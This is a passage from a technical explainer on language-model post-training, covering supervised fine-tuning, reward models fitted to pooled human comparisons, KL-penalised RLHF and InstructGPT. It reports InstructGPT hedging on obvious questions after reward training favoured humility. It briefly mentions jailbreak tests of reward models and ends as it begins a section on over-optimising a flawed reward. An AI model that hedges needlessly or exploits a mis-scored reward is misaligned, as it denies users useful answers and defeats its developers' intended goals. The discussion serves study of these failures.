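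This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't settle Schulman's point. Both experiments count errors on facts the model already knew, and every training example gives an answer, whether or not the model knows it. Neither measures whether the model becomes less likely to say "I don't know" about things it never knew.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point fall to about 2 points by adding a loss term. They saved a copy of the model after one pass on known facts, then penalised the forward KL from the copy to the model during further training. The model still learned the new facts almost as well. In training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points with the penalty. The penalty didn't make the model worse at following instructions.

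### Diversity can move in either direction

Researchers often find that assistants give a narrower range of answers than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) asked in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* whether SFT itself causes this. They measure diversity by the collision probability, C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. The collision ratio is the model's C divided by the target population's, so a value above 1 means too little diversity and a value below 1 means too much.

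In the gum corpus, C is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The half-trained model has a C of 0.38 and a ratio of 0.83, so it is slightly too diverse. The model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time has a ratio of about 2.1.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ √KL(p‖π)

which means that a model close enough to the target in forward KL must have nearly the right diversity. Finite data can cause errors in either direction. Random variation between training runs and systematic errors in the probabilities both raise C on average. But if the model's errors take probability away from the target's common answers, C can fall by more than those effects add.

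They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. They fine-tuned each on answers from three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The prompt described a demographic group, and the model chose one of the listed answers. Three of the models started with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

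Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes moved the ratio away from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to 0.99. A model could also have a ratio of 1 while giving wrong answers that are as diverse as the human ones. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compared the answer distributions directly, and found that the model's also moved closer to the human ones, including for respondents held out of training.

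In a second experiment, the same models learned from human solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet dataset. Exact matches between whole programs are rare, so the researchers compared program structure. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models wrote less diverse programs than the human programmers and both Qwen models wrote more diverse ones, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1.

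These results suggest that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the diversity of its training data and does not inherently narrow the model's answers. But a few thousand polished answers in one house style may contain very little diversity.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and called the result LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment". They argued that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pre-training, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style of answer to give.

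LIMA's claim about knowledge has held up fairly well. Gekhman and colleagues found that models pick up new facts slowly in fine-tuning, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn the question format in only a pass or two. But LIMA's recipe has not become the norm. The Apertus developers used millions of examples, and the survey experiments needed thousands just to get the diversity right. Using a large dataset doesn't prove that a small one would have failed, but developers now expect this stage to teach more than a good conversational style, including worked reasoning and tool use.

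### Training on the model's own best answers

Demonstrations don't have to come from people. A developer can sample several answers from the model, keep the ones that pass some test, and fine-tune on those. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or filtered likelihood. If π₀ is the model that wrote the samples and a(x, y) is the chance that the filter accepts answer y, the accepted answers follow the distribution

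p₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × a(x, y) / Σ π₀(y′|x) × a(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Training then minimises the forward KL from p₁ to the model, as in any other SFT. The preference comes in through a, which determines the dataset, and the loss is still maximum likelihood.

Suppose the model gives the gum myth 60% of the time, the correct answer 30% and the quiz question 10%. A filter accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the myths and none of the quiz questions. Of all samples, 27% are accepted correct answers and 6% are accepted myths, so correct answers make up 82% of the new dataset. If the model fits this dataset exactly and the developer repeats the process, their share rises to about 98%.

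After k perfect rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, the model's distribution is proportional to π₀ × aᵏ, where π₀ is the initial distribution and a is the filter's acceptance probability, so the filter's consistent mistakes also compound. If it accepts a persuasive falsehood 95% of the time and the truth 90% of the time, each round raises the odds of the falsehood relative to the truth by about 6%. More rounds would make the model worse even though the filter rarely rejects the truth.

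Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered samples avoids some of the problems with human demonstrations. The model trains on prefixes it generated, which reduces exposure bias, and on facts it can already produce occasionally. But this doesn't fully prevent guessing. If the model samples enough birthdays for a person it has learned nothing about, one will eventually be right, and a filter that checks only the date will accept it. Training on that answer also reinforces guessing. Developers can reduce this problem by dropping questions that the model almost never gets right.

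The method also discards much of the information the filter could provide. Barely acceptable and excellent answers count equally once they pass, and rejected answers contribute nothing to the loss. If the developer keeps every accepted answer, easy prompts dominate the training data. With ten samples per prompt, a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time yields nine examples on average, while one it gets right 1% of the time has less than a 10% chance of yielding any.

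Douglas and colleagues used the same idea when they retrained a model on the games it had won. The gradient of this method is closely related to that of reinforcement learning. Games and programs are easy to test, but somebody has to judge samples of open-ended advice, and ten answers to each of 100,000 prompts would require a million judgments per round.

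## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A reward model replaces most of this human judging. People compare a limited number of answers, and the developer trains a network to predict which answers they prefer. The network can then score millions of new answers without further human comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons

To build a preference dataset, a developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, usually from a language model, and asks an annotator which is better. People make these comparisons more reliably than they give marks out of ten, which are noisy and poorly calibrated. Sharma's Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, give the example of a summary of an earthquake report that might get 3.2, 4.1 or 6.6.

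*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists people, other language models and known correct answers as sources of preference data. Datasets vary a lot in size. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one open reward model trained on 80,000 pairs and another trained on more than 2.4 million, some of them synthetic.

Comparisons contain information that ordinary text lacks. A corpus may contain both the myth about gum and the correct answer, but it rarely records that someone read both and preferred the correct one. Annotators can also recognise a better answer than they could write, which matters for tasks like storytelling, where there is no single right answer. And because the answers usually come from a model, the comparisons cover mistakes that models make. Annotators' choices also reflect their own tastes, including a preference for typical-sounding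 text.

### From verdicts to a loss

In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's chance of winning a comparison is proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The second form follows from dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)). Multiplying the probabilities of the recorded verdicts and taking the negative logarithm gives

loss = Σ −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

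Minimising this loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes the fit as minimising forward KL from the recorded preferences to the predicted ones, and as ordinary logistic regression. The answers serve only as inputs, so a reward model can give a high score to an answer that nobody would write. The reward model is often a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for the whole prompt and answer instead of a probability for every token.

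Suppose a reward model gives the gum myth a score of 0, the correct answer 2 and the quiz question −1.

| Comparison | Score difference | Probability that the first wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against myth | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Correct answer against quiz question | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Myth against quiz question | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

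Writing d for r_chosen − r_rejected, the gradients are

∂loss/∂r_chosen = −(1 − σ(d))

∂loss/∂r_rejected = 1 − σ(d)

Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict. If an annotator prefers the correct answer to the myth, a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores moves each by 0.12, and the correct answer's chance of winning rises from 0.88 to 0.90. If the annotator prefers the myth, each score moves by 0.88 and that chance drops to 0.56. If the scores differed by 6, a verdict for the higher-scored answer would move each by only 0.002, so pairs the model already ranks confidently change the scores very little unless the annotator disagrees.

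Over many comparisons, the difference between two answers' scores settles where the predicted win rate matches the observed one. If 88% of annotators choose the correct answer, the difference settles at log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If all of them choose it every time, the difference can grow without limit. The difference therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another. It measures how much better the answer is only if stronger preferences are also more consistent.

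### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of the differences, so the predicted verdicts and the likelihood stay the same. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2 for an answer about gum and 5 for an answer about tax doesn't show that the tax answer is better. The scores also can't show whether the best answer to a prompt is good or merely the least bad. A network that scores every prompt will end up with some constants, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine them. Comparisons across prompts could, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for collecting some in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt.

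Preference data are also extremely sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank language models. Its 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in just one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model gets around this by learning which features of answers tend to win. It predicts an answer's score from similar answers rather than counting that answer's wins.

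As Sun and colleagues explain, the Bradley–Terry model follows if each answer has one true value, annotators perceive that value with random error, and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The exact shape of that distribution is fairly unimportant, but the assumption of one true value is much harder to defend when annotators want different things. Swamy and colleagues call the model unreasonable for data pooled across raters, even though pooling is necessary at scale.

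### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Suppose annotators compare the plain correct answer about gum with a fuller one that explains when to see a doctor. Most are curious and slightly prefer the plain answer, but a fifth are parents whose child has swallowed a whole packet. The table gives the value of each answer to each group on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Plain answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
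| Curious readers (80%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worried parents (20%) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average value | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons won | 80% | 20% |

If annotators always choose the answer they value more, the plain answer's fitted score is log 4 (about 1.39) higher than the fuller answer's, even though the fuller answer is worth more on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the annotator's verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income.

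Their main theorem identifies what the score then measures. With unlimited comparisons, all pairs equally common and no restriction on the scores, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. The proof follows from the balance condition. At the maximum of the likelihood, each answer's predicted wins match its observed wins:

Σ_b p(a beats b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

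If we count each answer as tying once with itself, both sides increase by one half. The right side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher score.

Not all disagreement causes trouble. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden context only adds random variation with the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions the fitted scores have the same order as average utility. So ordinary carelessness may be fairly harmless. In the gum example, the distribution differs between answers because opinions of the fuller answer depend on who is reading it.

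They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from these comparisons. If the worried parents valued the plain answer at 0.4 and the fuller one at 0.5, every comparison would have the same result as before, but the average would be 0.56 for the plain answer and 0.50 for the fuller one, so the plain answer would be better.

With three or more answers, the Borda count can also depart from majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people like blue best. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

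Without green, blue would win three votes to two. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an answer can also change the winner.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires unrestricted reward functions, and that rules based on linear reward functions cannot reproduce the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if each comparison has a single labeller. It also cites a result from Liu and colleagues that majority preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle as the pool of annotators grows. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of scores can represent all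 three preferences.

### How much this can cost users

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by learning from pooled comparisons. They assume each user assigns every answer x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). When κ is large, choices follow utilities closely. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of users.

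If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10. More consistent users make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. Someone who picks the better answer nearly every time does so whether the difference is moderate or huge.

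A numerical example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose κ is 5 and a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from any other. The remaining users get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison is an even split and the data don't distinguish a from the other answers. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

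For RLHF without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 when κ = 5. For large κ, it can be at least roughly κ. The distortion can be far worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose nearly all users find answer c very useful, a slightly useful and b useless, while a tiny minority wants only b. Almost every comparison involves c, and both a and b nearly always lose to it, but the minority's votes can give b slightly more wins than a and therefore a higher score. If the reference model hardly ever produces c, the policy is mostly limited to a and b, and training favors b even though almost everyone finds it useless.

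In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with κ. The cause is misspecification, a problem for any maximum likelihood fit. When no scores can match all the win rates, the fit most closely matches those of the pairs that occur most often. This construction needs comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's output, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much real users lose. They also apply to Chatbot Arena's rankings, since its leaderboard uses the same kind of fit.

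### How accurate are reward models?

A reward model can be misspecified and still be useful. Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best answer. They therefore propose an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer was chosen or rejected, and they compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Their argument applies when scores have the wrong scale, but pooling comparisons can also produce the wrong order. The scale matters too once training weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

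Reward models often rank answers correctly when the answers are plainly right or wrong. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly on picking the one acceptable answer out of four (guessing would score 25%). The best model in mid-2025 averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. One group of questions had several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and tested whether reward scores differed more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

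Reward models' scores depend heavily on the test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top models exceeded 95% on the original RewardBench, partly because of flaws in that test, while the best scores were 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench.

Reward models do worse when the right answer depends on what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then rewrote the question so that only one style fitted. For example, one version asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 models ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer out of four 49% of the time. The prompts stated what the user wanted, so missing context can't explain the errors. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests the preferences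 of individual users, the best model scored below 76%.

A reward model's accuracy matters more for choosing among sampled answers than for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, gains levelled off quickly, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or were trained on different kinds of prompts, so the top reward model on a leaderboard may be a poor choice for a given project.

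### Proposed repairs

One repair replaces the single score with a distribution of scores. In the simpler version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the loss for a comparison is

−log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s²_chosen + s²_rejected))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is still maximum likelihood. A large s suggests that people disagree about the answer, or that they judged it by different standards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader family of such models.

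The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden difference in standards. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, and a version that spread its probability over a fixed set of scores preferred it 32.1% of the time. When the researchers penalised answers with uncertain scores, the second model's rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The benefit thus came from treating disagreement as a reason for caution, which wouldn't suit every case. In the gum example, the penalty could count against the answer that worried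 parents need.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its answer, and looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. In the colour example, that policy always answers blue. If preferences form a cycle, it picks among the answers at random. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without a KL limit. But it can't recover information that the comparisons lack. Given the plain and fuller answers about gum, it would still choose the plain one, because 80% of annotators do.

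Another option is to let the policy's answers depend on the user's groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single policy that takes group memberships as input, and extends the distortion guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Those losses are much smaller than the worst-case bounds, although four coffees are a very simple test. The method also requires each user's group memberships, both in training and in use. A bare question about chewing gum, for example, isn't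 enough to identify the person asking as a worried parent.

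## Maximising reward while staying close to the original model

Once a developer has a reward model, the next step is to train the policy to write answers that score well. For each prompt, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model. Written out over all possible answers y, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Both sums average over the policy's own answers, so the text corpus now has an influence only through the probabilities of the reference model.

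### The optimal policy

A little algebra gives the exact optimum. Taking −β outside both sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every answer the reference model can produce, but it needn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total Z turns it into a distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

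and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is π*, which makes the KL divergence zero.

In the chewing-gum example, the reference model gives the myth a probability of 0.6, the correct answer 0.3 and the quiz question 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 2 and −1. At β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.1 × e⁻¹ = 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 2.85, gives the third row of the table.

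| β | Myth | Correct answer | Quiz question | Average reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | under 0.001 | 1.93 | 1.02 |

Tuning multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(difference in reward/β). The correct answer's reward is 2 higher than the myth's, so at β = 1 its odds against the myth rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 1 to 2 up to 3.7 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same difference in reward means that annotators prefer the correct answer 88% of the time, or at odds of 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds.

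As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every answer and the policy stays at the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they keep their old proportions. A simple case is a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the reference model gives right answers a total probability of q, then *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives their total at the optimum as

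σ(log(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β)

With q = 0.3, this is 54% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.25. It stays below 100% for any positive β, so the penalty always leaves some wrong answers if the reference model produced any.

An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because giving it any probability would make the penalty infinite. It is almost as hard to make very rare answers likely. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 5 and a reference probability of one in a million. At the optimum for β = 1, its probability is only about 0.005%. Lowering β to 0.25 raises this to about 35%, but the penalty then does little to restrain other changes to the model.

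Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes Z but not π*, so it doesn't matter that comparisons don't determine this constant. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior distribution over answers and exp(r/β) as evidence about which answers people want. π* is then the posterior, which training approximates.

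In the gum example with β = 1, subtracting 2 from each reward makes the highest reward zero, and the exponentials become 0.135 for the myth, 1 for the correct answer and 0.050 for the quiz question. These can be read as the probabilities that a judge would call each answer good. A random answer from the reference model is called good with probability 0.6 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.050 = 0.386. Given that an answer is called good, the probability that it is the correct one is 0.3/0.386, or 0.78, as in the table. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling from the reference model and keeping each answer with its probability of being called good, which is the filtering step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Fitting a model to the kept answers would minimise forward KL from the posterior, while the penalised objective minimises reverse KL to it.

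Korbak and colleagues also derive the objective as a lower bound on a log-likelihood. With β = 1 and no reward above zero:

log P(good) = log Σ π(y) × [P(good|y) π_ref(y)/π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) log [P(good|y) π_ref(y)/π(y)] = expected reward − KL(π‖π_ref)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the example, log P(good) is −0.95. The bound is −1.5 for the untuned model and exactly −0.95 for the optimal policy. Statisticians call this method variational inference. It brings back a likelihood, that of the "observation" that an answer is good, but training the policy only tightens the bound and leaves this likelihood fixed.

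The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty is there at all. Without it, the best policy gives the correct answer every time, or for a request for a poem, the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search for good answers, because expected reward gives no credit for variety. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent or more repetitive. One might reply that a translator needs only one good translation. Their answer is that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. (Whether the reverse KL itself narrows a model's answers is a separate dispute.)

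They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, whereas a method that minimises forward KL to a similar target works about as well as the usual recipe. This is a fair argument for thinking in terms of target distributions, but it can't show that the reward is dispensable, because the reward helps define the target in both methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) makes the milder claim that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution.

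The analogy with Bayesian inference is inexact in a few ways. The prior of 0.6 on the myth is the rate at which people write it, so the posterior of 0.21 does not represent anyone's degree of belief that gum stays in the stomach. In ordinary inference the strength of the evidence comes from the data, but here the developer sets it by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings like β. It also does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

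### One step of training

Computing π* directly would require summing over every possible answer to get Z. Developers instead sample answers and nudge the policy. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). The last sum is an average over the policy's own answers, so a batch of samples can estimate it. To include the penalty, replace r(y) with the penalised reward R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Developers also subtract a baseline b, often the average reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. The difference R(y) − b is the advantage. Side by side, the two kinds of step are:

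maximum likelihood: average of ∇log π(y), over answers from a dataset

policy gradient: average of (R(y) − b) × ∇log π(y), over answers from the policy

Maximum likelihood and the policy gradient both change the log-probability of whole answers through the same backpropagation. They differ in where the answers come from and in the weight each answer gets, which is always 1 for maximum likelihood but can be negative for the policy gradient.

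The next table shows one step of size 1 from the reference model in the gum example, with each answer treated as a single token. Before the step, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero. The baseline is the average reward, 0.5.

| Answer in the batch | Weight | Myth after | Correct after | Quiz after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, as a demonstration | 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
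| Correct answer, sampled (30% of the time) | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Myth, sampled (60%) | −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Quiz question, sampled (10%) | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In the last row, penalising the quiz question makes the myth more likely, because the lost probability goes mostly to the myth, which is already common. A step on a single sample can easily point the wrong way, and only the average is reliable. Averaged over the three possible samples, the myth's score falls by 0.30, the correct answer's rises by 0.45 and the quiz question's falls by 0.15.

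As the policy moves away from the reference model, the log-ratio reduces the advantage of the answers the policy favours. At the optimum for β = 1, the penalised reward is 2 − log(0.78/0.30), or about 1.05, for the correct answer and 0 − log(0.21/0.60), also about 1.05, for the myth. The quiz question has the same penalised reward, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy.

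Real answers have hundreds of tokens, and with one score per answer, the basic method gives every token the same advantage. Training on a good answer therefore also reinforces its clumsy phrases. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the early systems used, limits how far each update moves the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular later method, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

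The penalty is also easy to implement wrongly. Programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, using either the plain log-ratio log(π/π_ref) or a less noisy formula, u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π. Both are correct on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate can still give a wrong gradient, depending on where in the training calculation the programmer puts it.

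| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Correct gradient; stable | Averages to zero, so no penalty; sometimes unstable |
| u − 1 − log u | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Gradient of a forward KL at each token; stable |

The lower right-hand cell is the version that GRPO made popular. Many projects that specify a reverse KL have therefore been applying something closer to a forward KL, token by token. In mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correct version at β = 0.05 did better by a relative 6% on mathematical problems and 19% on college science questions. With a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Smaller values of β generally gave better results, but in these tests a program checked each answer against the known one, which leaves much less room for error than a learned reward model does.

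### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the fine-tuned model on about 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started as.

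Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole training process, including the demonstrations. The fairest test of the reward stage alone is the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

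InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The improvement on TruthfulQA was smaller, and the smallest model trained with the final recipe did not improve. The final tuning of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

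InstructGPT can hedge even when the answer is obvious. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, which led the reward model to favour hedging and the policy to hedge more.

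### Mixing likelihood back in

Reward training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to add the pre-training objective to the reward objective:

expected reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) + γ × (average log π(x) over pre-training texts)

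The new term is the ordinary maximum likelihood objective on the pretraining corpus, weighted by γ. Adding it reversed most of the drops in benchmark performance and raised InstructGPT's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, with little effect on contractors' preferences. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

Raising β worked less well than adding the likelihood term. It reduced the reward a good deal and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A larger β probably fell short because the reverse KL covers only answers that the policy writes to the tuning prompts. If customers seldom ask for translations, the penalty does little to preserve the model's ability to translate. The likelihood term covers whatever the pre-training corpus contains.

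More recent experiments support the same conclusion. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, with different penalties to preserve their mathematical ability. The table rescales the mathematics scores so that 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty.

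| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Forward KL among correct answers only | 72 | 75 | 46 |

Minimising forward KL from the reference model amounts to maximum likelihood training on that model's answers, so the second row is closely related to the mixed-in term. The figure of −340 means the 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the reverse KL penalty than with no penalty. The size of this figure is probably misleading, because the scale magnifies small differences if the unpenalised model forgot little.

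The third row is the paper's own proposal. It preserves the proportions among correct answers but removes the full penalty's limit on their total probability. Its advantage in retaining mathematics is slight, though it also scored a little higher on chat than the full forward KL did. It needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, which most advice and conversation lack.

### Over-optimising the reward

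The optimum π* is only as good as the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a fourth answer about gum with probability 0.001. This answer is long, confident and dangerous, and the reward model scores it 5 when its true value is −2. The other three scores are correct.

| β | Probability of the dangerous answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
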